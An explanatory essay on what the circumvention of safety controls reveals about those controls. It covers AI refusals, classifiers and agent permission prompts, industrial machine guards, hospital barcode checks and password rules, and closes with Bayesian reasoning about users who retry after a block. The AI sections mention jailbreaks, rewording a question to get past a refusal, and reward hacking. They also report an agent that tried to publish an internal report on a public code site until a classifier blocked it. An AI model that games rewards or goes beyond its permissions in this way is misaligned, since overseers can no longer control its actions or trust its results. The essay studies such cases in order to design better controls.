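# What circumvention of AI safety controls reveals about the controls

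## Controls, circumventions and what one can say about the other

A safety control on an AI system is any measure placed between an actor and an action to prevent, check or record harm. Developers build some controls into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, and place others around it. A safety classifier is a smaller model that screens requests, outputs or actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A permission prompt requires a person to approve an action before an AI agent (a model that runs programs, edits files or uses other tools) can take it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a monitor tracks its behaviour once it is in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine several layers of controls, yet attackers still get past them at a high rate.

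Circumvention means getting past a control by a route its designers did not approve, whatever the motive. A workaround is a circumvention by someone trying to do legitimate work. For example, a pharmacist who is refused an answer about fatal doses might get one by rewording the question. A poisoner who gets an answer with the same words has also circumvented the control, but has not used a workaround.

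### Error, exception and complaint

Circumvention is intentional, which distinguishes it from honest error. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, calls an unintended action an error and a deliberate departure from a rule a violation, and it classes circumventions and work-arounds as violations. A programmer who clicks "approve" in the wrong window has made an error, but setting the tool to approve everything is deliberate. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. HSE warns that investigators often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations, and HPOG's *Human error and non-compliance*, a briefing note on human performance, even lists an "unintentional" type of non-compliance, in which someone breaks a rule because they misread it.

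A sanctioned exception bypasses a control by a route the designers provided, such as an appeal or an override. Whether an act counts as one can depend on where it happens. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a setting that skips every permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using this setting outside isolated environments. The same command is therefore a sanctioned exception when a programmer types it on a disposable test machine, but a circumvention on a machine connected to a company's live database.

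People who only complain about a control leave it in place, and either comply or go without what it blocks. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational about its computer security rules. Eight employees described raising concerns that seemed to go unnoticed, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve matters. These numbers are small, but the researchers think the general impression that the organisation did not listen gave employees a justification for making their own arrangements. Complaints can provide the same information about a control as circumvention does, and people may turn to circumvention when complaining changes nothing.

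### Two ways for a control to fail

A control produces a false positive when it blocks or flags a harmless action, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Suppose that a classifier screens 1,000 harmless chemistry questions and 10 dangerous ones, and blocks 50 of the harmless questions and 9 of the dangerous ones. It has 50 false positives and one false negative. Although it blocked 90% of the dangerous questions and only 5% of the harmless ones, 50 of the 59 questions it blocked, about 85%, were harmless. A stricter setting might catch the tenth dangerous question but block 150 harmless ones. Some developers deliberately accept this tradeoff, and the band of probably harmless requests that they choose to block is called a safety margin.

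Fifty people in the example have an honest reason to look for another route, but the one person whose dangerous question went through has no reason to do anything further. A record of circumventions will therefore contain much about false positives and little about false negatives. Counting false negatives requires planting dangerous cases and observing the results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test of permission prompts. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. A classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The permission prompt failed as a control whenever a tester approved the command, although none of those testers had circumvented it.

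False positives can also lead to false negatives later. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes a power failure at an AT&T telephone switching station that served New York's airports. Staff had disabled the alarms that warned of running on battery power because of repeated false alarms. When a real but manageable outage came, the missing warning was one of several errors that let it grow until it grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

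### A user, a developer and an agent

In the simplest case, a model refuses a user's request. If the model should have answered, the refusal is an over-refusal, and the user loses the answer and the time spent looking elsewhere. The control benefits whoever a dangerous answer would have hurt, and the developer, who avoids the blame. An honest user gains almost nothing from it on that occasion, and trying again takes a few seconds. Some users do want the forbidden material. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards were meant to block.

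A developer under a deadline has more to gain from the control, but also more to lose. A programmer who must approve an agent's actions one by one cannot start a long task and walk away. The prompts protect the programmer's own files, but much of the benefit goes to the employer and to customers whose data the agent might damage. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly. A company preparing to release a model faces a similar problem on a larger scale, because evaluations delay its staff but mostly protect the public. That protection is also uncertain. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* relays the finding that evaluations before deployment do not always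 predict behaviour in the real world, which makes it easier for a team to persuade itself that a shorter test is enough.

Doing a tested task properly burdens an agent only in that it may take more steps, or be less likely to earn a passing score, than some other way of satisfying the test. The benefit of an honest result goes to the developer and to the customers who will rely on the score. If training rewards the score, it will tend to strengthen whatever method reaches the score most easily, including methods that skip the task. This pattern is known as reward hacking, and it doesn't require the agent to want to cheat. In one incident inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which a classifier prevented. In 2014, Alter had asked when software could design and perform workarounds by itself, listing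 this among the questions a theory might help answer.

### Why a circumvention is evidence

Circumvention is informative about a control because the actor has compared the burden of complying with it, *c*, to the burden of circumventing it, *g*, both as the actor perceives them. *g* includes the effort of finding and using another route, the expected penalty, and any harm to others that the actor cares about. A deliberate circumvention is therefore evidence that *g* was smaller than *c* for that actor at that moment.

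We cannot tell from the inequality whether complying was hard or going round was easy. People will climb through an open window if the door takes ten minutes to unlock, and some will do so even if it takes ten seconds. Nor can we tell whether the control is worth having. The harm it prevents falls mostly on other people, so that harm enters *g* only as far as the actor knows and cares about it. Someone who will never meet the people a control saves may therefore circumvent it, even if it saves many lives.

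The idea has a basis in research on office security. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) found that employees' decisions to comply depended on the actual and anticipated costs and benefits to themselves, and on the perceived costs and benefits to the organisation. They likened an employee's willingness to comply to a financial budget, which managers can overspend. A slide presentation on that work, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost and that the load accumulates from task to task. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about a single control, because the rule that people break may be no worse than the others and may just have come last.

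### How a workaround comes about

Alter's theory covers what happens before and after the comparison. He defines a workaround as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing work system, made to overcome or bypass a perceived obstacle to a goal. A work system is the arrangement of people, procedures, information and technology that produces something for a customer. A workaround requires an established process or policy, somebody with a goal connected to it, a perceived obstacle to that goal, and somebody who can imagine and carry out another way. The definition excludes accidents, mistakes, formal redesign projects and attacks by outsiders.

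His definition is wider than the one above because it allows personal goals and dishonest acts. It covers psychiatrists who fudge diagnosis codes as well as nurses who get round a broken scanner. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a control, because a fraudster's success mainly shows that *g* was low, while persistent workarounds by people doing their jobs suggest that *c* was high. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that studies had applied the word "workaround" to different phenomena, which makes some of their theoretical conclusions doubtful.

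One of Alter's cases, which he takes from earlier research on a hotel chain, shows the steps.

1. **Intentions and goals.** Managers, system designers and staff each want something from the system, and their aims may not match. The chain wanted to restrict internet use on its internal network, and its sales staff wanted to reach customers.
2. **Structure.** These intentions, along with habits that have grown up over time, produce rules, performance targets, monitoring and rewards. The chain limited email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked common social networks.
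3. **Perceived need.** The rules meet a particular situation and someone sees an obstacle. Hotel managers and marketing staff could not keep up relationships with customers outside the hotel.
4. **Possible workarounds.** People think of other routes and weigh the costs, benefits and risks of each, including the risk that someone notices. What they can think of depends on what they know.
5. **Selection.** They choose one, or decide against all of them.
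6. **Execution.** Staff quietly used mobile devices to connect to the faster networks reserved for guests. One marketing manager paid for a private network connection from home, with the tacit support of two superiors.
7. **Consequences.** Some are local, as when the work gets done. Others land elsewhere: business traffic had moved onto networks that the chain meant for its guests.

People compare *c* and *g* in the fourth and fifth steps, but the earlier steps largely set the terms of that comparison. A company that pays its staff by output and never checks how they produced it has biased the comparison before any obstacle appears. The last step can also affect the second, because a successful workaround often becomes a routine. Alter cites a hospital study in which interns passed a list of workarounds on to the next intake. Such a routine may outlast the fault that prompted it, in which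 case the people following it have not compared *c* and *g* themselves, and their behaviour is evidence about earlier conditions.

Alter has limited evidence for his sequence, which he calls "basically rationalist". He developed the theory by fitting it to examples from some 300 articles, many of which gave too little detail to confirm that every step had occurred. His search also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then dropped. These missing cases matter for the central claim because in them the actor made the comparison and chose to follow the control.

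### Attack, symptom or indiscipline

People who study or run controls make different assumptions about what a circumvention is. On the security view, it is an attack, and the right response is to close the route. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, includes misuse in its classification of attacks on generative AI, describing it as attackers trying to get round restrictions on a system's outputs. Vassilev, in a presentation of that classification, defines misuse as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions imposed by the system's owner. Neither definition depends on motive, so the pharmacist and the poisoner fall into the same class. This is reasonable because a defender usually cannot see motives, and dishonest people can also use a route that an honest person has found.

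The human-factors view treats circumvention as a symptom of poor design. In *Human error*, written for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) argued that after an accident, how and why the defences failed matters more than who blundered. *Comply or die is dead*, which draws on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees, concludes that employees break security rules mainly because they perceive a conflict between security and productive work. In *Mismorphism*, Smith, Koppel and colleagues (2015) report that well-meaning users in fields from healthcare to finance systematically work around the controls in their computer systems. Kirlappos and colleagues found that all 118 of their interviewees understood that the information they handled was important, and that 108 took active steps to protect it.

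This evidence comes largely from people explaining their own conduct, and anyone who has broken a rule has a motive to blame the rule. Kirlappos and colleagues also recruited their interviewees through a company newsletter, which may have drawn employees who cared about security more than most. Even a well-intentioned workaround can be unsafe. One interviewee carried files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which the researchers give as an example of a false sense of security.

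On the enforcement view, circumvention is a failure of discipline. Reason calls a closely related attitude the person approach and rejects it for medicine, but he explains its appeal. People are seen as free agents who can choose between safe and unsafe conduct, and when something goes wrong it seems obvious that some individual was responsible. He also grants that the operators at Chernobyl wrongly broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Some circumvention is plainly in bad faith. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, interviewed an employee who used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that, if anything went wrong, "they get it in the neck, not you". Even regulators who favour redesign allow for punishment. *Human factors*, from the Australian offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, describes most violations as well-intentioned but refers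 sabotage to disciplinary procedures.

Closing a route and punishing its users both raise *g*, while redesign lowers *c*. Raising *g* works best against people whose purpose is harmful, because nobody wants to make a harmful task easier. Raising it for everyone can backfire. Adams and Sasse describe security departments that regard users as inherently insecure and so introduce stricter mechanisms, which demand more effort and reduce users' motivation, and this confirms the departments in their opinion. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot discipline everyone when most employees break a rule, and that a sanction it does not enforce deters nobody. Lowering *c* is also risky, since a control that places no burden on honest people may not hinder attackers either. Practical advice tends to combine the remedies. For rule-breaking that has become routine, *Reducing Errors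 and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish safety regulator HSA, recommends closer supervision as well as the removal of unnecessary rules and unrealistic workloads.

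## Why people bypass machine guards, hospital checks and password rules

Much of the evidence about why people bypass controls comes from factories, hospitals and offices. Researchers there have tried to measure the bypass incentive, which is the time or effort a person saves, or the better result they get, by bypassing a control. It is the part of *c*, the burden of complying, that bypassing the control removes. An organisation that can estimate this incentive in advance can learn that a rule obstructs people's work before anyone breaks it.

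### Machine guards

Guards on industrial machines keep workers away from moving parts. Many have an interlocking device, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Engineers call removing a guard or disabling its switch "defeating" the guard.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study published by Germany's accident insurers, used one questionnaire to ask about a thousand safety experts for general estimates and another to record about 200 machines in detail. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives the main results. The experts estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of the protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily defeated another 23%. The 37% total is an average of the experts' estimates, not a count of devices.

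Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire when they found a machine that someone had tampered with, and they asked its operators what would improve it. The 202 cases showed that some machines had special modes that operators could not use without tampering. Another major reason for tampering was not being able to see the work well. Of the answers about when tampering was necessary, 372 named setting up the machine, but only 143 named normal automatic running. Fear and penalties did little to discourage tampering, because operators rated the added danger well below the inspectors' rating and in many cases nobody punished them. Both facts lower *g*, the burden of circumventing, and a better guard would not change either of them.

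The insurers' association repeated the survey across all industries between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. These are percentages of machines, whereas the 2006 study counted devices, so the two surveys cannot establish a trend. However, 57% of the respondents thought that the practice had declined over the previous decade.

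Of the respondents, 45.4% said that movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were frequently or permanently out of action, while only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something crosses a beam. DGUV attributes this difference to workers finding these devices less of a hindrance. The devices may also be harder to disable, in which case a higher *g* explains some of the difference.

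### Scoring a task with and without its guard

IFA, the insurers' research institute, developed a matrix for estimating the incentive to defeat protective devices during each task on a machine. Haghighi (2020) describes it in *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool*. An assessor fills in one matrix for each protective device, with a row for each task and its modes of operation. The assessor first records whether the mode permits the task and whether a worker can do the task without defeating the device, then rates each possible benefit of working without the device as none, minor or significant. Tomei's (2012) trade magazine article, *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, lists eleven such benefits, including faster work, greater precision, a better view, less physical effort and fewer interruptions.

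The matrix gives one of three results:

- **High:** the answer to either question is no, whatever the benefits.
- **Present:** both answers are yes, but defeating the device brings at least one benefit, even a minor one.
- **Low:** both answers are yes and defeating the device brings no benefit.

Suppose a worker setting up a milling machine has to move a new cutting tool towards a piece of metal while watching the gap between them. The worker cannot see the gap with the door shut, and the interlock stops the tool when the door is open. The machine's manual mode permits the task, but nobody can do it without defeating the door switch. These two facts are enough for the assessor to rate the incentive to defeat the switch as high, without rating any benefits of doing so.

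The manufacturer could add a setting mode that lets the tool move with the door open, but only at a quarter of its normal speed and only while the worker holds down a button. The answer to the second question then becomes yes, and the benefits start to matter. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) recommends measures of this kind.

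| Version of the machine | Does the mode permit the task? | Can a worker do it without defeating the switch? | Benefits of defeating the switch | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door switch only | Yes | No | Irrelevant to the result | High |
| Setting mode, with the button on a distant panel | Yes | Yes | Less effort: significant. Faster work: minor. Better view: none | Present |
| Setting mode, with the button on a handheld control and the tool starting close to the metal | Yes | Yes | None | Low |

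The switch is no harder to defeat in the second and third versions. The incentive to defeat it falls in the second because the worker can see the gap, and falls further in the third because slow movement over a short distance adds no noticeable time. Slow movement and the button now protect the worker in place of the closed door, and somebody still has to establish that they do so well enough. The matrix cannot show this because it rates what the worker gains and leaves out the harm that the guard prevents. It also leaves out the effort and penalties that make up *g*.

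The matrix's middle category is so broad that one minor benefit of bypassing gives the same result as a dozen significant ones. Tomei prefers to score each benefit and also look at the total, because several small conveniences may together tempt someone. Haghighi found no sign that anyone had tested or validated the matrix.

### A duty to reduce the motive

The international standard for interlocking devices, ISO 14119, gives designers some responsibility for people's incentive to bypass the devices. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to an earlier edition that alternative modes of operation can avoid the temptation to defeat a device. The 2013 edition requires designers to minimise the motivation to do so, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, guidance from Fortress Safety, a company that sells interlocks. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on "Design to minimize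 the motivation to defeat", which covers the design of the system first and then additional measures against defeat. An annex on motivation is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but imposes no requirement.

In *A new app* (2018), IFA goes further and argues that a machine that gives workers a high incentive to defeat its guards cannot count as safe and that companies must not put it into service. On this view, the manufacturer of the first milling machine above has sold a defective product, even if the door switch works perfectly and every injury follows a deliberate act by a worker. Formal approval does not settle whether a machine is safe. Haghighi and her co-authors cite the 2006 German study, which found that half of the bypassed machines carried the CE mark, the European mark of conformity.

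A factory cannot easily redesign a machine it already owns, and some of the pressure on its workers comes from the factory itself. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2019) therefore adapted the idea into a four-step tool for machines in use, described in *A holistic assessment tool to estimate the probability of bypassing safeguards*.

1. The assessor lists the machine's activities and modes of operation.
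2. The assessor records whether workers already bypass the safeguard.
3. The assessor identifies which incentives exist, from a list of 72, and rates their effect.
4. The tool combines these answers into a probability of bypassing: low, moderate, significant or high.

The 72 incentives come from earlier literature and fall into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and corporate climate. The last two groups include incentives that the IFA matrix omits, such as workers underestimating the risk and managers tolerating bypassing.

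In 2020 the researchers had five safety practitioners try the tool on 18 machines and 37 activities at four Quebec factories. Workers bypassed safeguards during 20 of the activities. The practitioners concentrated on machines and activities where they knew or suspected that bypassing occurred, so this figure is not a rate for industry as a whole. They gave favourable answers to 82% of the questions about the tool, which covered matters such as its ease of use and the accuracy of its ratings. Their approval is weak evidence that the ratings were accurate.

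The four levels are also less predictive than the word "probability" implies. A moderate rating means that workers have incentives to bypass the safeguard but do not do so now, and a low rating means that they have no such incentives. All 20 activities with bypassing were rated significant or high, and no safeguard that workers left alone was rated above moderate. But the assessor had already entered in the second step whether workers bypassed the safeguard, so this agreement is weak evidence that the tool could have predicted bypassing.

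At one factory, the assessors marked 45 incentives to bypass the guard when clearing jams on a conveyor, and workers did bypass it. They marked 40 for maintenance of a press, but workers left its light curtain alone. At another factory, the assessors found only two incentives to bypass the guard when repairing a gas flame and camera, yet workers removed it. One of the two was that the job required removing the guard, and this incentive applied to all eight bypassed activities at that factory. Assessors at the first factory may have marked incentives more freely. Still, the comparison suggests that many irritations matter less than being unable to do the task with the control in place, which is how the IFA matrix treats them.

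### Barcode checks in hospitals

A barcode check is meant to stop a nurse from giving a patient the wrong medicine. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and software compares both with the prescription. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these checks at five hospitals. They shadowed nurses at two and interviewed staff and managers at all five. They also attended meetings and analysed records of overrides.

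Researchers studying hospital barcode systems for medicines identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts or door frames and scanned those, and some carried several patients' scanned medicines on one cart. The researchers also found 31 causes, including torn or smudged labels, soaked wristbands, failing batteries, unreliable wireless connections, medicines without barcodes, and emergencies. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines that they charted.

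Many of these causes, like the milling machine's lack of a setting mode, make it impossible to do the work as the control requires. For example, a nurse cannot scan a missing label. The override rates probably understate how often nurses got past the check, because scanning a copied barcode in the corridor leaves a record that looks like an ordinary bedside check.

What a nurse does after getting past an obstacle affects whether the hospital learns about it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) distinguishes two responses to a problem at work. In first-order problem solving, people finish the task without addressing the cause, while in second-order problem solving they also address the cause, for example by telling whoever is responsible for it. A nurse who only borrows sheets from another ward is doing first-order problem solving, and the laundry keeps delivering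 too few.

Staff can get past a failed check without reporting the problem that caused it. *Workarounds* (Deutsch, 2017) describes two cases from incident reports by Pennsylvania hospitals. In one, a nurse could not scan a medicine because part of its barcode was missing. The nurse called the pharmacy, which said to type in the patient's details and document the confirmation by hand. The patient got the medicine, but the call did nothing about the faulty label. In the other case, a scanner rejected a medicine that was not on the hospital's standard list. The pharmacy approved an override and also asked for a report to the hospital's incident system, so that someone could investigate.

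Deutsch's third case also began with a damaged barcode, on a high-risk medicine for a patient in isolation. The nurse gave the medicine, then went back to the store to scan an undamaged package for the records. The scan showed that it was the wrong medicine for that patient. The nurse in the first case had replaced the failed check with another one before acting, whereas this nurse scanned only afterwards, too late to prevent the error. Both had much the same reason for departing from the procedure, so a hospital cannot tell from the cause of a workaround whether it was safe.

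First-order solutions are attractive for the same reason as circumvention. Reporting a bad label takes the nurse time now, while the benefit goes mostly to other nurses and later patients. Some of these solutions also make the underlying problem worse. Deutsch mentions staff who hide scarce equipment such as infusion pumps, which helps their next patient but worsens the shortage for everyone else.

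### Passwords and shadow security

In offices, controls often interrupt work that is less visible than milling, and the burden can come from many small demands. Adams and Sasse's study of passwords, mentioned above, combined 139 responses to an online questionnaire with 30 interviews. Employees had to remember several passwords and change them regularly, and many coped by writing them down or choosing a series of related ones. Making a password long, unique and frequently changed makes it harder to guess, but together these rules required people to remember more than they could, which encouraged habits that made the passwords easier to steal.

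Some rules also didn't suit the way people worked. Employees who shared files and responsibilities as a team saw little point in separate passwords for each member. Adams and Sasse also found that security departments told users little about actual threats, so users had to decide for themselves what needed protection. Some took great care over personal records and less over commercial information that their employers wanted to protect. These employees also saw little danger in a breach, which lowered *g*, and an assessor who rated only the inconvenience of each password would miss this.

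Earlier research had often treated compliance with security rules as a choice between obeying and disobeying. In their interviews, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found another response, which they named shadow security. Employees who cared about security but thought they could not follow the official policy devised a substitute, usually without the security department's knowledge. The researchers advise organisations to learn from these substitutes rather than simply stamp them out, because they show what compromise between risk and work the staff consider workable.

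The employee with the unencrypted memory stick, for example, evidently needed to move files and found the approved method unsuitable. Deleting the files afterwards shows that the employee also saw a danger in leaving them there. An employer could address both concerns with encrypted sticks or an easier way to transfer files. Approving the existing practice would be a mistake, since anyone who found or stole the stick before the files were deleted could read them. A substitute practice shows what people need much more reliably than it shows what is secure, because employees can only allow for the dangers they know of.

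### Necessity, habit and bravado

The explanation so far has been that people bypass controls because the controls obstruct their work. This assumes, as Tomei states, that a rational worker would not defeat a protective device without something to gain. That is true in a sense, but the gain need not have anything to do with the job. James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) classifies violations by the reasons behind them.

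- **Routine violations** are habitual short cuts. They flourish where the short cut saves a little effort and nobody punishes it.
- **Optimising violations** serve a personal aim, such as excitement or showing off, more than the task.
- **Necessary violations**, also known as situational violations, occur when people cannot get the job done, or think they cannot, while following the rule.

Reason's earlier work also describes exceptional violations, which are isolated departures in unusual circumstances.

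The bypass incentive should be interpreted differently for each kind of violation. The milling machine without a setting mode makes violations necessary, and redesigning it removes the need for them. A routine violation may have started as a necessary one and continued after the fault was gone, or people may only ever have done it to save a few seconds. An optimising violation gives the least information about the control, since someone who removes a guard to impress colleagues might do so however convenient the guard is. The matrix does not list this motive among its benefits. The Canadian tool comes closer, since its behavioural incentives include operators acting as though they are experienced.

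Workers can pick up the habit of bypassing guards from supervisors and from manufacturers' staff. In the DGUV survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards at the respondents' companies, most often while installing or testing a machine. Just over half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. In companies where managers tolerated this, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Redesigning guards would not by itself change what new workers learn from a supervisor who ignores an open one.

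A worker's claim that the job required bypassing the guard is easier to check than the worker's motive, which is one advantage of asking about the task before the person. Someone who knows the machine can try the task with the guard in place while an observer checks whether it can be done and how much longer it takes. If the task is easy with the guard on, the claim is wrong, though the worker may have believed it.

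### Workarounds that injure people

A more serious objection is that sympathy for people who bypass controls may obscure the harm they do. Otto's *Checklist* (2019) reports an estimate by safety experts that defeated safeguards cause a quarter of all workplace accidents involving stationary machines in Germany. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the later survey, reports that they cause about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. In that survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. An operator who believes that experience makes a guard unnecessary may be badly wrong, and the person hurt may be a colleague who does not know the guard is off.

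These injuries strengthen the case for finding out why people defeat guards. The German insurers that compensate the injured developed the matrix and offer it for free. They also want firmer management. DGUV found that 36.8% of companies where managers tolerated defeated safeguards had had an accident as a result, compared with 17.9% of other companies. Some of this gap may reflect other differences between the companies. Small firms tolerated the practice more often and paid less attention to it when they bought machines. A company can enforce the use of guards and also remove the reasons people defeat them.

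Workarounds in medicine are harder to judge, because following a safety rule can harm a patient. *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?* (Clark, Lawton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 papers on workarounds of written safety rules, and more than half of the papers were about medicines. Organisational causes, such as workload, poor training and conflicting rules, appeared in 25 papers, while causes related to the individual clinician, such as fatigue, personal preference and long experience, appeared in 16. Most workarounds had several causes, so a hospital that looks for a single culprit or design flaw will often miss other causes.

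The papers differed on how workarounds affect safety. Nine described them as unsafe, six reported no resulting error or harm, and eight found that they both helped and hurt. For example, skipping a second nurse's check of an injection may let a wrong dose through, but waiting for that nurse delays treatment, which has its own risks. In another study in the review, 73% of physicians had bypassed a safety restriction on concentrated potassium solution by transferring it from prefilled syringes into empty ones, because they thought a patient needed the drug in that form.

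More papers reported benefits for patients than harm, by six to four. This is weak evidence that workarounds are safe, because Clark and colleagues recorded perceived effects, and much of the evidence came from interviewing or observing the staff who used the workarounds. They also included only papers that took a "safety II" perspective, which holds that variation is not inherently dangerous and that safe organisations depend on people adapting. Studies that treat every departure from a rule as a failure would not have qualified. The review provides stronger evidence that competent staff regularly face conflicts between a rule and a patient's needs than that they resolve those conflicts correctly.

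## How to infer a control's fault from the way it is circumvented

A hospital that finds nurses scanning copied wristbands knows its barcode check has failed, but not why. The real wristbands may be unreadable, the procedure may be too slow, or the nurses may see no point in it. To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to work out what else would be true under each one and then look for it.

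### Five explanations

Most deliberate circumventions have at least one of these explanations:

1. **The control blocks too much.** It stops harmless actions by mistake, such as a pharmacist's question about fatal doses.
2. **It measures the wrong thing.** People can satisfy the control without doing what its designers care about. An employer who checks only that staff have opened every page of a safety course will give certificates to people who read none of it.
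3. **Complying costs too much.** People can do their work under the control, but it takes more time or effort than they are willing to spend.
4. **There is no legitimate route for a real need.** HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. The site had harnesses but nowhere to attach them.
5. **The control is sound and the actor wants what it forbids.** The poisoner who asks the pharmacist's question is an example.

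A control can correctly block an action, such as carrying files on an unencrypted memory stick, and still leave people without a legitimate alternative. Removing the control in that case would mistake the fourth explanation for the first.

Kirlappos and colleagues gave a shorter list of reasons why employees don't comply with office security policies: compliance is impossible, it is too burdensome, or they are unaware of the policy or the risk. An investigator should check whether the person knew about the rule and the risk before considering the five explanations. Someone who has never heard of a rule has not deliberately circumvented it, and someone who knows the rule but not the risk may only need to have the risk explained.

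Four questions help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Who circumvents? | What do they do with the result? | Would they accept another route? | Does circumvention fall when complying gets easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks too much | Mostly people whose harmless actions it blocked | Harmless work | Yes | Yes, once the mistaken blocks stop |
| Measures the wrong thing | Anyone who gains from a pass | Present the pass as proof of work they did not do | Only if it gives a pass as cheaply | Only if honest work becomes the cheapest way to pass |
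| Complying costs too much | Many of the people subject to it, especially when busy | The work they would have done anyway | Yes, if it is quicker | Yes |
| No legitimate route | People with that need, including careful ones | Meet the need, then follow the control again | Yes, if it meets the need | No, until someone provides a route |
| Sound control | Usually a few people, often repeatedly | What the control exists to prevent | No | No |

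A single fact about how people circumvent a control rarely identifies the control's fault. NOPSEMA describes routine violations as those that most members of a workplace commit, and HSE says sabotage is very rare. If nearly everyone circumvents a control, malice is an unlikely explanation, but the control may be too slow, too broad or badly aimed. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of workers believed that following every rule would make the work late. This suggests that complying took too much time. However, 80% also thought the rules existed mainly to pin blame on someone, and people who believe that may ignore even a rule that is easy to follow.

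### How much one sign should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an investigator's view. In its odds form, the rule is:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are how many times more probable one explanation is than another before the investigator sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however striking it looks.

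Suppose a filter screens 100,000 requests, each from a different user, and 1,000 of them are malicious. The filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. Among blocked users, 80% of the malicious ones and 20% of the legitimate ones try again. These numbers are invented, though researchers have used chat logs to study what real users do after a refusal.

The prior odds that a user is legitimate are 99 to 1. The filter blocks 5% of legitimate requests and 90% of illegitimate ones, so a block reduces the odds by a factor of 18, to 5.5 to 1. After a block, 20% of legitimate users and 80% of the others retry, so a retry reduces the odds by a factor of 4, to 1.375 to 1. So 58% of the people who retry are legitimate. If the filter blocked only 0.5% of legitimate requests and nothing else changed, the figure would be 12%.

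| | Filter that blocks 5% of legitimate requests | Filter that blocks 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Legitimate users blocked | 4,950 | 495 |
| Malicious users who retry | 720 | 720 |
| Legitimate users who retry | 990 | 99 |
| All users who retry | 1,710 | 819 |
| Legitimate share of retries | 58% | 12% |

With either filter, a blocked malicious user is four times as likely to retry as a blocked legitimate one, so a retry is always some evidence of malice. But the 5% filter blocks so many legitimate users that they still make most of the retries, and its operator should find out why it blocks so many harmless requests. Most retries against the 0.5% filter come from people who want what it forbids, and making it more lenient would mainly help them.

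The percentage of blocked users who retry can also mislead, because it can rise when a filter improves. It is 29% with the 5% filter (1,710 of 5,850) and 59% with the 0.5% filter (819 of 1,395), since the better filter no longer blocks thousands of people who would have given up.

### Users who leave and attackers who pose

The calculation relies on retry rates that an operator may not know. Suppose that only 4% of blocked legitimate users try again, because the rest switch to another product. With the 5% filter, legitimate users would then make 198 of 918 retries, or 22%. The filter would look much more accurate, although it still blocked 4,950 harmless requests. An operator who assumed that 20% had retried would infer only 990 mistaken blocks from those 198 retries. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) makes the same point about reports of harm: calculating how often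 harm occurs from the reports requires estimating or assuming how often people make true and false reports.

The legitimate users' share also depends on whether the operator counts people or attempts. If each of the 720 malicious users tried ten times and each legitimate user tried once, legitimate users would make 990 of 8,190 retries, or 12%. The much better filter produced the same share.

Attackers can also imitate the signs of honest use. Suppose 60% of legitimate users who retry mention a medical job, and 50% of malicious users do so because they have learned that it helps. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so the claim is very weak evidence. A sign is more useful if it is hard to fake. A pharmacist could show a professional licence to get access through an approved route, while most poisoners could not. But some honest users also lack a licence or don't want to identify themselves,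 so not using that route does not prove bad intent.

### What the records leave out

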